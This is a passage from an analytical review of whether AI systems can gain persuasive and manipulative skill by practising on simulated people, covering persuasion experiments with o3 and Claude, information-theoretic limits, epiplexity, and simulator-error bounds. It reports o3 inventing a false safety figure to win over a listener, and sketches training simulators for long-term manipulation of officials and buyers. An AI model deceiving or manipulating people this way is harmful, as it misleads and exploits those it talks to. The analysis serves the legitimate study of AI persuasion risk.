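Suppose the listener likes all three things and gives a proposal one point for each it raises and minus one for each it lowers. With scores made up for illustration, a game could look like this:

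| What the listener knows | A | B | C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The five facts at the start | 0 | 0 | 1 | C |
| Also that A speeds up development and C reduces safety | 1 | 0 | 0 | A |
| All nine facts | 1 | 2 | 0 | B |

In the revealed condition, the persuader can see what the listener knows and likes. In the hidden condition, the persuader can't, and has to find out by asking. Talking at random rarely works. If a persuader names *n* facts at random, with repeats allowed, the chance of mentioning both useful facts and neither of the two harmful ones is

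(7/9)ⁿ × [1 − 2(6/7)ⁿ + (5/7)ⁿ]

The first factor is the chance of avoiding the harmful facts every time, and the bracket is the chance that both useful facts come up among the other seven. The result peaks at about 7.5%, when *n* is 6.

In the first experiment, the listener was a bot that always chose the best proposal based on the facts it had. It answered questions about what it knew and liked, but it volunteered nothing, and rhetoric had no effect on it. The persuaders were 124 people, whose games came from an earlier study, and OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model (one that works through a problem in text before answering). In the second experiment, which recruited 152 people, human listeners replaced the bot. They were given likes and dislikes and earned a bonus for choosing well by them. In the third, which recruited 79 people, listeners kept their own values, which the researchers estimated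 from a survey. The table shows how often the listener chose the persuader's proposal, with the number of games in brackets.

| Listener | o3, hidden | Humans, hidden | o3, revealed | Humans, revealed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bot (about 200 games per cell) | 6% | 29% | 65% | 22% |
| Person playing a role | 51% (43) | 34% (44) | 66% (35) | 35% (62) |
| Person with own values | 43% (23) | 37% (57) | 94% (18) | 54% (48) |

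Against the bot, o3 did far better than humans when it could see the bot's information and preferences, and no better than chance when it couldn't. When these were hidden, o3 disclosed 5.3 facts and asked 4.7 questions per game, while humans disclosed 2.5 and asked 6.1. In one game it invented a ten-point swing in safety to persuade the bot, which gave its stock reply about being perfectly rational. o3 could work out which facts would move a listener whose preferences it could see, but when it couldn't see them, it seldom gathered the information it needed, much like the persuader in the earlier example who recited statistics to everyone instead of asking a question first. This is evidence against the third premise, because o3 had much of the ability to predict but lacked the skill.

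How much was missing is less clear. Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?*, had found the same pattern in o1-preview, an earlier reasoning model, and then varied the hidden condition. The model won about 20% of games under the normal instructions, 60% after reading an example of a well-played game, and 80% when it had to choose explicitly, on every turn, between asking and disclosing. The improvements are large, though each variant had only 20 games. Evidently o1-preview could use the answers once it had them, and mainly failed to ask. A defender of the third premise can say that a model that only needs to be given those two options nearly has the skill already. But a hint in the instructions that it might ask about preferences wasn't enough, so the model still had something to learn from practice.

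Moore and colleagues explain their results by distinguishing two styles of theory of mind. Causal theory of mind treats beliefs and desires as causes of behaviour. Someone who has it can work out what another person would do with different beliefs, and can notice when they know too little about that person to tell. Associative theory of mind links visible cues to likely behaviour. For instance, one can learn that people look for things where they last saw them without ever thinking about beliefs. Association is enough when the persuader can see what the listener likes and only has to match facts to it, but it gives the persuader no reason to find out what the listener likes.

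On this account, humans have both styles and o3 may have only the associative one. The researchers concede that scores can't show whether this is true. Trouble planning several steps ahead, keeping track of information or dealing with an unusually unhelpful partner could produce the same pattern. The success of o1-preview with a menu seems to fit a planning failure at least as well as a failure to understand what beliefs do.

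With human listeners, o3 scored higher than the human persuaders in all four comparisons, though the difference was statistically significant only in the revealed condition. It barely changed its approach, and with role-players in the hidden condition it asked just 0.4 questions per game and still won half the time. One reason is that people, unlike the bot, volunteer what they want. Another is that the bot kept its first preference whenever two proposals tied, while people could go along with the persuader without ending up worse off. The role-players' choices were never worse for them than the bot's would have been. But the researchers calculated that, given the same conversations, the bot would have agreed in only 2% of the hidden games, whether the persuader was o3 or a human. In the third experiment, persuaders could also change what the listener cared about.

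These figures need some caution. The researchers dropped 182 of 413 games from the second experiment and 224 of 422 from the third because the listener's opening choice didn't match the listener's values. The 94% in the table is based on 18 games.

o3 also dates from April 2025, and much stronger models have replaced it. There seems to be no published rerun of the hidden condition on its successors. Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, come closest, with a task in which the player has to produce beliefs without talking anyone into them. The goal might be for Liam to believe that Ava is in the break room when she isn't. The player moves people and objects around so that Liam sees some events and misses others. GPT-5 succeeded in about 80% of 600 tasks and was the only one of six models to beat the human participants.

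For each task, the models also answered questions about the beliefs in a finished story with the same structure. Among the 440 tasks that involved a false belief, Gemini 2.5 Pro answered the questions correctly in 84% but produced the beliefs in only 34%. GPT-5 answered correctly in 77% and produced the beliefs in 80%. It succeeded at 74 of the 102 tasks whose questions it had got wrong. So the gap between understanding and influence had closed on average in GPT-5, although success at one did little to predict success at the other. A current model may therefore no longer fail to question the bot in MindGames. However, the characters in Slater and colleagues' tasks go wherever the player sends them, so the tasks test planning around beliefs more than dealing with people.

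### Persuading without reading the listener closely

Zamani, Esfahanian and colleagues (2026), in *PERSO*, scored the two abilities separately on real arguments from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and award a "delta" to any reply that changes their mind. The researchers took one reply that had won a delta and one that hadn't from each of 200 threads. In one task, models had to pick the reply that had won the delta. In another, they had to forecast the belief, emotion and intention that the original poster would express after reading each reply, choosing each from four options.

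Better forecasters didn't always pick more winners. Google's Gemma 27B picked the winner 71% of the time, but it forecast emotions no better than guessing (26%) and beliefs only moderately well (60%). DeepSeek-V4-Pro forecast 80% of beliefs correctly but picked only 62% of the winners. The nine-point difference in picking winners could be partly luck, since there were only 200 pairs, and larger models tended to do better at both tasks. Qwen 3.5 397B picked the most winners, at 76%, which was one point above the best of only three human participants.

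Picking the winner still requires a prediction about a message, but not an account of the reader's mind. A program that generates many messages and keeps the best needs exactly this kind of prediction. Surface features may partly predict the winner, since the winning replies were on average 56% longer than the losing ones. But scores fell only modestly when Zamani and colleagues removed the pairs with the most uneven lengths.

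*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides much more evidence, from 18,978 conversations with 6,923 listeners. In three of its four experiments, listeners rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, exchanged text messages with a human or an AI system arguing for it, then rated it again. The conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic. Most of the human persuaders competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They included the best performers from a four-round persuasion tournament, canvassers from a fundraising firm, and elite debaters. The debaters, four of them world champions, had chosen the topics and spent about eight paid hours researching them. The table gives the shift each group produced, compared with the control chat, and the AI systems'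 lead.

| Human persuaders | Shift in points | AI's lead in points |
|---|---|---|
| Random lay people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best tournament performers | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Forty-three of the debaters spent about eight hours with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. They used more facts afterwards, but their persuasiveness didn't improve significantly. The AI normally wrote 294 words per message, almost instantly, while debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited it to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points (95% confidence interval −1.7 to +1.6).

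The limit also cut the AI's checkable factual claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims on a logarithmic scale accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. The number of accurate claims accounted for 75%, and false claims were about as closely associated with persuasion as true ones. The AI's advantage therefore seems to have come largely from delivering more information faster.

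The speed-limit experiment is good evidence that volume matters, but the link between factual claims and persuasion is only a correlation between group averages. Nobody knows exactly why more claims persuade. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that each claim may add a little, that a long list may be impressive in itself, or that more claims may make listeners likelier to hear the one argument that suits them. If the last explanation is right, volume substitutes for a model of the listener, like giving everyone both the statistics and the story in the earlier example with two types of listener. Some attention to the listener may have mattered too, because people felt less understood by the slowed-down AI than by the fast one.

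The AI's advantage extended from opinions to donations. In the fourth experiment, listeners could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, a charity for which the canvassers' firm had raised money for years. Compared with a control chat, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and Claude Opus 4.6 by 21.3 pence. In this experiment, the AI was instructed to explain concretely what a donation achieves.

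### How deep must a simulated listener be?

If someone can persuade without a detailed model of the listener, persuading and predicting are different abilities. That doesn't strictly refute the third premise, which says only that whoever can predict people can also persuade them. The hidden condition of MindGames is a better counterexample. But persuasion by volume still breaks the circle in another way, because a system could acquire the skill without first having the deep understanding of people that was supposed to come with it.

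It also lowers the demands on the simulator, which has to be right only about the reactions that success depends on. For a 14-minute text chat about public policy, a very crude simulated listener might be enough. It could agree a little more with every new factual claim, up to the numbers of claims that Hackenburg and colleagues observed, and have no moods, memories or beliefs about the persuader. A model that learned to pile up facts by practising on this listener might well persuade real people. This is a conjecture, since nobody in these experiments trained a system that way, but writing such a listener would not require great skill at persuasion.

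A defender of the objection can reply that a short chat with a willing stranger is not the kind of manipulation people fear, partly because its effects fade. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their listeners again in September 2026, a median of 10 months after the conversations about policy, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, they could no longer detect any effect on giving. Somebody who wants lasting cooperation from an official, or a signature from a purchasing manager who is hiding her budget, has to come back many times and adjust to what happened before. The official and the manager may have more in common with the bot, which volunteered nothing, than with paid participants who said what they wanted.

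In a related suggestion, Moore and colleagues draw on the Elaboration Likelihood Model, a psychological theory that people sometimes weigh a message's content carefully and sometimes rely on cues that take less effort. A flood of information may work mainly on people who rely on cues. The researchers expect that humans might out-persuade o3 when listeners are more reflective, because humans can build an argument around a particular person's beliefs, but they haven't tested this. Richens and colleagues' proof that competence at long sequences of goals requires a world model also supports the defender.

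The reply is plausible, but the direct evidence for it is thin. Most of it comes from experiments with a bot that follows one fixed rule. Even with human listeners, human persuaders asked few questions, averaging 1.6 per game with role-players in the hidden condition and 1.3 with people who kept their own values. People, too, may do most of their persuading without planning much around what the listener thinks or wants. But if the defender is right, a simulator for manipulation over a long period would need simulated people who conceal what they want, remember how the persuader treated them last time and become suspicious when the persuader's story changes.

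## Can practice inside one's own model teach anything new?

According to the logical version of the circularity objection, a simulator can't teach its owner anything new. A very similar puzzle appears in Plato's *Meno* (trans. W. R. M. Lamb, *Plato in Twelve Volumes, Vol. 2*, 1924). Socrates admits that he doesn't know what virtue is and proposes to look for it. Meno asks how he can look for something without knowing what it is, and how he would recognise it if he found it. Socrates restates this as a dilemma in which nobody can inquire into what they know, because they already know it, or into what they don't know, because they don't know what to look for.

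Socrates thinks this is a bad argument, and answers that learning is remembering. He says the soul is immortal and learned everything before this life, so someone who recalls one thing can recover the rest. To demonstrate, he asks a slave boy who has never studied geometry how to draw a square with twice the area of a given one. The boy suggests doubling the sides, sees that this makes the area four times as large, and guesses wrongly again. More questions from Socrates lead him to the answer, which is to build the new square on the diagonal of the old one.

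In *Meno and the Paradox of Inquiry*, a handout for philosophy students at MIT, Haslanger considers the complaint that Socrates' questions gave the boy the answer to the geometry problem. One possible response is that two people who didn't know the answer, or one person thinking alone, could have had the same discussion. She also asks how the soul learned geometry in its earlier life, since the paradox seems to apply there too. She suggests that the boy may have learned the answer on the spot, by reasoning about what he already believed. He believed that doubling a square's sides would double its area, but counting the squares in a drawing showed him that he was wrong.

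A language model does have something like an earlier life, because it trains on a vast amount of human writing before it starts to practice. The question is whether practice can add to what it learned from that writing.

### What the data processing inequality rules out

Claude Shannon's theory of information, from 1948, gives the logical objection a precise form. The mutual information I(*X*; *Y*) is the amount by which knowing *Y* reduces uncertainty about *X*. Its unit is the bit, which is the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers were equally likely. A policy that a program learns in a simulator comes at the end of a chain:

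world → data → simulator → simulated experience → policy

Each link depends on the world only through the link before it. According to a theorem called the data processing inequality, information about the world can then never increase along the chain:

I(world; policy) ≤ I(world; simulated experience) ≤ I(world; simulator) ≤ I(world; data)

Li, Sun and Deng (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis*, give a short proof, which works for any two links. Call the world *W*, the simulator *M* and the policy *π*. There are two ways to add up what *M* and *π* together reveal about *W*. One can start with the simulator and add whatever the policy contributes, or start with the policy and add whatever the simulator contributes:

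I(*W*; *M*) + I(*W*; *π* | *M*) = I(*W*; *π*) + I(*W*; *M* | *π*)

The vertical bar means "for someone who already has". The policy comes from the simulator alone, so it adds no information about the world for someone who already has the simulator, and the second term is zero. The last term can't be negative, so I(*W*; *π*) can't be larger than I(*W*; *M*). Random choices during training don't change this, because they contain no information about people.

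Suppose flattery works on people in half of all professions and backfires in the other half, and a simulator is right about 80% of professions of either kind. The simulator contains about 0.28 bits of information per profession, out of a possible 1. A program could flatter a simulated accountant a million times and learn to predict its reaction almost perfectly, but if the simulator is wrong about accountants, this practice will only reinforce the error. However long the program practises, its policy will be wrong about at least 20% of professions on average.

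A signal from outside the chain can raise the limit if it also shapes the training. Li and colleagues show that such a signal *S* raises it by at most I(*W*; *S* | *M*), the information that *S* adds to what the simulator already holds. The signal could come from a program that checks proofs, or from a judge that stays fixed while the learner changes. *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (2025) describes a model that became better at conversational tasks with no training data, but it learned from the scores of a reward model, a separate program that rates answers. The paper links the limit of the model's performance to the quality of those ratings.

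Li and colleagues also trained a model to judge whether answers met a user's requirements, such as being concise. In one version, the model had no outside reference, so it had to guess the requirements and then learn from its own earlier verdicts. It accepted fewer answers each time until it rejected nearly all of them, although the answers hadn't changed. Its individual criticisms still looked plausible. Li and colleagues give no figures for this result, which comes from unfinished work, but it illustrates well how errors in a closed loop can go undetected from within.

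The inequality therefore confirms part of the objection, that a program practising only in its own simulator learns no new facts about people. But mutual information measures how much information a policy contains about the world, not how well the policy works. In the earlier example with two types of listener, the best policy was to ask a question first. That policy contains less information about listeners than the simulator does, since nobody could reconstruct the simulator's table of probabilities from it, but it works better than citing statistics to everyone.

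### What did AlphaZero learn?

AlphaZero is an extreme case of this difference, since it became superhuman at chess without any human games. In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) ask where the information in its network came from. The rules of chess and the learning algorithm are both short, while the trained network takes up megabytes. Yet by the two standard measures of information, AlphaZero seems to have learned almost nothing. In Shannon's theory, only uncertain things carry information, and the rules of chess are not uncertain. Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest program that produces an object. A short program containing the rules, the learning algorithm and the starting settings would eventually produce AlphaZero's network, so by this measure the network contains hardly more information than that program.

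Finzi and colleagues trace this odd result to the assumption that whoever receives the information has unlimited computing power. For such an observer, knowing the rules of chess is as good as knowing how to play it perfectly. Real observers have limited computing power, and for them working out what follows from known facts can be extremely hard. For example, the product of two large primes completely determines the primes, so under Shannon's theory someone who has the product gains no information from being told the primes, even though finding them can be very difficult.

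Their alternative, epiplexity (short for "epistemic complexity"), measures how much structure an observer with limited computing power can extract from data. Consider every program *P* that can assign probabilities to possible data *X* within a time limit *T*. One can describe the data in two parts, first the program and then whatever the program fails to predict. The program takes |*P*| bits. The rest takes log₂(1/*P*(*X*)) bits, which is less when the program gave the actual data a high probability. Let *P*\* be the program with the shortest total description on average:

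*P*\* = the program that minimises |*P*| + E[log₂(1/*P*(*X*))]

Here E is the average over the data that might occur. Epiplexity is the length of the best program, S_T(*X*) = |*P*\*|. The other part, H_T(*X*) = E[log₂(1/*P*\*(*X*))], is the time-bounded entropy, or what still looks random to this observer. A long series of coin tosses has high entropy but almost no epiplexity, because the best program is a short one that gives heads and tails equal chances. A string that repeats 01 has little of either. Data with high epiplexity contain many patterns that take a long program to capture. In practice, the researchers estimate epiplexity by training a neural network on the data and measuring how far, and for how long, its prediction error falls.

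An experiment by Finzi and colleagues shows computation creating such structure. It uses cellular automata, which are rows of cells, each on or off. At every step, a fixed rule determines each cell's next state from its current state and those of its two neighbours. The researchers started with random rows of 64 cells, applied a rule 48 times, and trained language models to predict the result from the starting row. They compared rules 15, 30 and 54. Rule 15 produces regular patterns, which the models soon predicted perfectly, so there was little to learn. Rule 30 produces apparent chaos, and the models made no progress. With rule 54, their predictions kept improving slowly as training went on, and the measured epiplexity was high.

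The three rules are equally short and take the same computation to run, but only rule 54 produced much that a model could learn. It creates patterns that move along the row and collide. A model without enough computation to work through all 48 steps can learn to recognise these patterns and predict their collisions. Similarly, chess tactics follow from the rules of chess, but a player with limited time has to learn them separately. Bargaining tactics may also follow from the way people react to single remarks, and still be new to someone who can predict each reaction.

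Finzi and colleagues also show that a model can learn a method that the program producing its data never used. In an example they take from Ilya Sutskever, a reader predicting the murderer's name at the end of a mystery has to work it out from the evidence, while the author may have chosen the murderer first. In their experiment, a program produced sequences of eight symbols using a table of the chances that one symbol would follow another. The researchers hid part of the table from the model. The model learned to use the chances it could see and to estimate the others from the sequence so far, although the program had never estimated any.

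Practice with simulated people can teach a program to make inferences that the simulator never had to make. For example, a simulator might give a purchasing manager a secret budget and then generate what she says. The program negotiating with her has to infer the budget from her hesitations and counter-offers, but the simulator doesn't, because it set the budget. Learning to make that inference would improve the program's social skill if real managers hesitate for the same reasons as the simulated one.

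Epiplexity measures the amount of structure, not its value. Finzi and colleagues emphasise that high epiplexity doesn't guarantee better performance on any particular task. When they trained models on chess games with the final position written before the moves, epiplexity was higher than with the usual order. These models were better at judging who was ahead in a position, but no better at chess puzzles. Similarly, a simulator full of people who behave in intricate but unrealistic ways would give a program plenty to learn, but much of it would be useless with real people.

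A program's own practice material may not stay rich in structure. Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain*, estimated epiplexity in the programming tasks a language model invented for itself. It fluctuated wildly from round to round instead of growing. The model became worse at solving problems, and the variety of tasks it invented collapsed. The experiments were small and the measure is new, so this is weak evidence about self-practice in general. Liu and colleagues recommend that such systems keep seeking information from outside.

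### Tipping an imaginary glass

People also learn from simulations that they run in their own heads. Aronowitz and Lombrozo, in *Learning through Simulation*, begin with two cylindrical glasses of the same height, one wide and one thin, with water at the same level in both. If somebody tips them at the same speed, which will spill first? People often get this wrong. But if they close their eyes, imagine holding the glasses and turn their hands until the water would spill, they often find the right answer, which is the wide one. (A half-full glass that is as wide as it is tall spills at 45 degrees, and one that is half as wide spills at about 63.)

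Aronowitz and Lombrozo argue that tipping imaginary glasses to find an answer is neither observation nor inference. It isn't observation because the imaginary glasses provide no evidence from the outside world. Someone who makes an inference has at least a rough sense of which premises support the conclusion and why, but people who tip imaginary glasses can't say what produced their answer or what justifies it. They may not even know whether it came from their sense of movement or from a mental picture. Social imagination often seems to work like this. A man may not know whether a joke would offend his sister until he pictures her hearing it, and then be unable to say what was wrong with it.

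Aronowitz and Lombrozo argue that simulation makes existing information available to parts of the mind that couldn't use it before, which they call representational extraction. A person's knowledge that wide glasses spill sooner could already guide their hand, and after the simulation they can also put it into words and reason with it. Repeating the simulation with fuller and emptier glasses shows which details matter. Over time, learners find out how their own model works and when to trust it, which lets them improve it. Aronowitz and Lombrozo call this self-training.

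Scientists use computer simulations in a similar way. In a case that Aronowitz and Lombrozo discuss, physicists had measurements from 2004 that seemed to conflict with a theory of how certain particles behave in a lattice. A simulation showed that the theory in fact predicted results like these. Without making any new measurements, the physicists could now see that the old ones supported the theory.

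They conclude that learners need simulation when real experiments are costly or risky and when they can't read off what their own models imply. Both conditions hold for a program learning to deal with people. A failed attempt can lose a customer or expose a deception, and a language model can't look up everything its training implies about purchasing managers.

Aronowitz and Lombrozo's main example of self-training is Hallucinated Replay, a machine-learning method that Erik Talvitie introduced in 2014. It trains a world model partly on situations that never occurred. Suppose a sales program predicts that a joke will amuse the manager and a discount will then make her sign. In fact the joke annoys her, and after hearing about the discount she asks for time to think. An ordinary method would teach the model that the joke annoys her, and that an annoyed manager who hears about a discount asks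 for time. Hallucinated Replay also trains the model on the predicted situation, teaching it that an amused manager who hears about the discount would ask for time too.

A program that plans several steps ahead feeds each prediction back into its model to get the next one, so an early mistake puts it in a situation that doesn't exist. Training on such false situations helps it bring its predictions back to what really happens. Hallucinated Replay has succeeded where comparable methods struggled with the same data, though it isn't better everywhere. It also gets more out of a real conversation rather than replacing it, since the correction in the example came from the real manager's request for time.

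Another of their examples shows why real attempts remain necessary. A golfer with a biased model of the game expects the ball to land further left than it does. The golfer can discover this bias only by comparing where the ball lands in an imagined swing with where it lands in a real one. A thousand imagined swings would all contain the same error, and could train the golfer to aim based on it.

### Correcting one's own mistakes

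A learner can find some errors without a real swing, as the slave boy did. Lombrozo's *Learning by thinking in natural and artificial minds* (2024) reviews cases in which people and AI systems learn without new observations, by explaining, simulating, comparing or reasoning. In one example, somebody asks GPT-4 whether 420 is 60% of 700. It answers no, then multiplies 700 by 0.60, gets 420 and corrects itself. GPT-4 had all the knowledge it needed from the start but didn't use it in its first answer.

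Lombrozo distinguishes corrective learning, which exposes flaws in what the learner already believes, from generative learning, which produces something new. She illustrates corrective learning with a physics study in which some thought experiments brought out people's correct intuitions about force and motion, while others brought out a common misconception. Many participants contradicted themselves, and afterwards they were less likely to endorse the misconception, presumably because they had noticed the conflict. This kind of checking is useful but unreliable. In another study, people unknowingly judged some of their own arguments from earlier in the session, and they rejected the invalid ones only about two-thirds of the time.

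Generative learning can connect facts the learner has never seen together. According to research Lombrozo describes, this is one reason language models often do better when they reason step by step. Their training text covers topics in clusters, and a series of short, reliable steps can link two clusters where a direct guess would fail. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) also finds that trained models have a good deal of unused ability. Very few examples were enough to bring out strong reasoning, and models could learn from text they had generated themselves, without a stronger teacher. Timothy B. Lee concedes that synthetic data might help models absorb what they have read, and these findings make that concession important.

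Something similar could happen with knowledge about people. Suppose a model's training data includes one text about purchasing managers' fear of being blamed for a bad purchase, and another about how a colleague's written recommendation spreads the blame. If no text connects these facts, the model may never suggest getting a recommendation before asking for a signature. A program that practises on a simulated manager can try this among many other moves and find that it works. The program then has a new strategy, although it has learned nothing about managers that wasn't already in the simulator.

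The logical version of the objection therefore fails, and it no longer gives reason for reassurance, because a system with no contact with people could become more socially skilled than an early test showed. Improvement stops once the program has found the best policy for its simulator. Nobody knows how far today's language models are from that point, but o1-preview was far from it in the persuasion game MindGames, which it won much more often once it had to choose between asking and disclosing.

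How far practice can correct a false belief depends on what else the simulator contains. Suppose a simulator wrongly predicts that purchasing managers sign when a seller sets a deadline. If simulated managers in longer conversations say that deadlines make them suspicious and then walk away, a program practicing with them may detect the contradiction. It can then infer that one of the two predictions is false, but not which one. The boy in the *Meno* could check his answer by counting squares, but the program has no equally reliable check and may discard the true prediction.

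The error is harder to find if nothing the simulator learned contradicts it. The simulator may have learned from sales manuals that deadlines work, while the real managers who disliked them stopped answering and never wrote about it. Its simulated managers would then all give in to deadlines and give convincing reasons for doing so. A program could practise on them indefinitely without exposing the mistake. Exposing it would take responses from real managers, or at least a count of how many never replied.

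## How accurate must a simulator be before training in it helps?

The first premise of the circularity objection is that practice in a simulator teaches the target skill only if the simulator is faithful, meaning that what works in it also works on real people. A simulator whose purchasing managers always give in to deadlines is unfaithful in that respect, but it may still show accurately how people respond to compliments, discounts and small talk. No simulator will match people exactly, so the premise is vague until we specify how close is close enough. Reinforcement learning has a standard result on this, the simulation lemma, which goes back to 2002 work by Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh.

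### How errors add up over a conversation

Suppose a conversation has *H* turns, and on each turn the persuader says something and the listener reacts. The conversation scores 1 if the listener agrees at the end and 0 otherwise. Let *e* be the simulator's largest error on any turn, measured by total variation, which is the share of probability that the simulator assigns to the wrong reactions. If a real manager would accept a meeting 30% of the time and the simulator predicts 31%, the error on that turn is 0.01.

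Now imagine the same policy talking to a real manager and a simulated one side by side. The real and simulated probabilities overlap by at least 1 − *e*, so one can pair the two conversations in such a way that both managers react identically on any given turn with at least that probability. While their reactions have been identical, the policy says the same thing to both. The two conversations therefore match from beginning to end with a probability of at least (1 − *e*)ᴴ, and matching conversations have the same result. It follows that

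|real success − simulated success| ≤ 1 − (1 − *e*)ᴴ ≤ *He*

For 20 turns and an error of 0.01, the middle expression is 0.182 and the simpler bound, *He*, is 0.2. A policy that persuades 70% of simulated managers might therefore persuade only half of the real ones.

In *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, Lobel and Parr (2024) use the same overlap argument to tighten the original lemma's bound, and they prove that it can't be tightened further without extra assumptions. In a conversational version of their worst case, real managers never walk out, but simulated managers have a 1% chance of leaving for good on every turn. A policy that always succeeds in reality then succeeds in only 0.99²⁰, or 81.8%, of simulated 20-turn conversations. The gap is this large because every error lowers the simulated success rate and nothing that happens later can reverse a walkout.

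Simulator error can also mislead a learner that picks whichever policy does best in simulation. Suppose the best policy would succeed 70% of the time in reality and a poor one 30%, but both score 50% in the simulator. The learner may well pick the poor one and lose 40 percentage points. Lobel and Parr show that the loss can be no larger than this, because the policy that does best in simulation falls short of the truly best one by at most twice the error in the lemma, here 2*He* = 0.4.

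This guarantee is weak. To be sure of losing no more than 5 points over 20 turns, a developer would need an error of at most 0.00125 per turn. For 200 turns, which might be a few months of dealing with one official, the error could be no more than 0.000125. Nobody could measure a person's reactions that precisely. The requirement is even stricter when each turn has its own reward, because the possible loss then grows with the square of the number of turns, as *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains.

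However, the lemma describes the worst case, and a simulator without a guarantee may still teach well. *e* also depends on what counts as a different reaction. No simulator can predict the exact words a manager will use to say yes, so an error measured over exact words would be close to 1 for every simulator. The bound is useful only if *e* excludes differences that don't affect what happens next.

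The bound also has to cover the moves that the trained policy makes. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) gives a version of the lemma that averages the error over the situations and actions the policy reaches in the simulator. The simulator can therefore be very inaccurate about remarks the policy never makes without affecting the bound. But training changes which remarks the policy makes, and it may favour ones that few people have tried. Suppose a company has records of 100,000 remarks by its sales staff, of which 100 are veiled threats. A simulator built from these records has an error of 0.5 on the threats and 0.001 on everything else. Its average error over the records is only about 0.0015, but for a policy that learns to make a threat on every turn, the average error is 0.5.

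This is the mathematical form of the objection's second premise, that the simulator must predict reactions to skilful moves. Existing simulators do have such gaps. The simulated users in *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026) were trained and tested with a single AI assistant, and the paper lists a wider range of assistants as a next step. Nobody knows how they would react to an assistant that behaved very differently.

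### Which errors change the choice?

The lemma treats all errors of the same size alike, but some matter much more than others. In the earlier example with two types of listener, the best policy was to ask a question first and then choose between statistics and a personal story. The table shows what happens to that choice when one number in the simulator is wrong.

| Simulator | Statistics to everyone | Story to everyone | Ask first | Real success of the policy it favours |
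|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 34% | 30% | 51.3% | 51.3% |
| Type B accepts statistics at 0.6 (really 0.1) | 54% | 30% | 51.3% | 34% |
| Type A accepts the story at 0.3 (really 0.1) | 34% | 42% | 51.3% | 51.3% |
| Type A accepts statistics at 1.0 (really 0.5) | 64% | 30% | 79.8% | 51.3% |

If the simulator overestimates how well statistics work on type B, reciting statistics to everyone looks best. A learner that trusts the simulator then stops asking first and loses about 17 points. If the simulator exaggerates how much type A likes the story, nothing changes, because the best policy never tells type A a story. The last error, at 50 points, is as large as the first and makes the forecast for asking first far too high, but the learner still acquires the right policy.

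Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, developed a general account of which errors a planner can tolerate. Planning programs usually rate a situation by adding the immediate reward to the value of whatever situation comes next. For a policy *π* and a function *v* that assigns a value to every situation, this step is

T_π *v*(*s*) = E[*r* + *v*(*s′*)]

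where *r* is the reward and E is the average over the policy's actions and the reactions to them. (The full version also discounts later rewards.) Two models are value equivalent, for a given set of policies and a given set of functions, if this step produces the same result in both models for every policy and function in those sets. The simulator that exaggerates type A's liking for the story is equivalent to reality for every policy that never tells type A a story. It isn't equivalent for the policy of telling everyone the story, which it rates at 42% instead of 30%.

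Value equivalence requires more than leading to the same choice. The simulator in the last row of the table teaches the policy of asking first, but it isn't value equivalent to reality for that policy. Still, a value-equivalent model can leave out a great deal. Grimm and colleagues argue that the principle helps explain the success of MuZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaZero, which learned its own model of the games it played. They also prove that fitting a limited model to predict as accurately as possible may produce one that leads to flawed plans, even when an equally simple model would have allowed perfect planning.

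The more uses a model has, the more accurate it must be. Each additional policy or function rules out more models, and when the sets include every policy and function, only a perfect model qualifies. Premise 1 is therefore much too strong for a simulator that has to teach one kind of sale with a few familiar moves, but much closer to the truth for one that has to teach every way of influencing anybody.

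Ordinary measures of accuracy can miss the errors that matter. *Beyond State Consistency* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied language models that simulate a shopping website by predicting the text of the next page. The researchers damaged correct pages in two ways. One version left out products the shopper didn't want, and the other left out the one product the shopper was looking for. The first version scored 0.86 on a common measure of textual similarity and the second scored 0.97, because deleting a single product changes very little text. GPT-4o, acting as a judge, also preferred the second version, even though it made the shopper's task impossible.

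Huang and colleagues then trained a simulator to preserve the shopper's next decision instead of the page's wording. The share of pages it predicted exactly barely changed, from 79.05% to 79.19%, but plans made in it worked better. Of the tasks a small shopping agent could complete on the real site, the share it also completed by replaying a plan from the simulator rose from 34.5% to 48.3%. GPT-5, a much stronger agent, gained only one percentage point. A simulated purchasing manager might have the same fault as the damaged page if it sounded exactly like a real one but lacked the one suspicion that decides the sale.

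### When training finds the errors

Training makes a simulator's bad errors more likely to matter, because it searches for whatever scores well, and a policy can score well by benefiting from a mistake as well as by being good. This is called model exploitation when the gains come from the simulator's errors and vanish outside it. Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026) observe in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* that a model can be 99% accurate on average and still fail at one crucial point, which a learner can then visit repeatedly.

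A rough calculation shows how much damage this does. Suppose a program tests 1,000 opening lines in a simulator. Their real success rates average 30% and follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 points, and the simulator's errors have the same spread. The line with the highest score will appear to succeed about 53% of the time but really succeed about 41%. Half of the apparent gain over the average is real, so practice in this simulator helps a good deal even though it is quite inaccurate.

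Now we add 1,000 bizarre openings that nobody has tried. They are no better on average than the others, but the simulator predicts their success less accurately, with errors that have a standard deviation of 20 points. The highest-scoring opening will almost always be a bizarre one, with a score of about 97% and a real success rate of about 34%. The extra options make the program's choice worse because the highest scores now come from the openings the simulator predicts least accurately.

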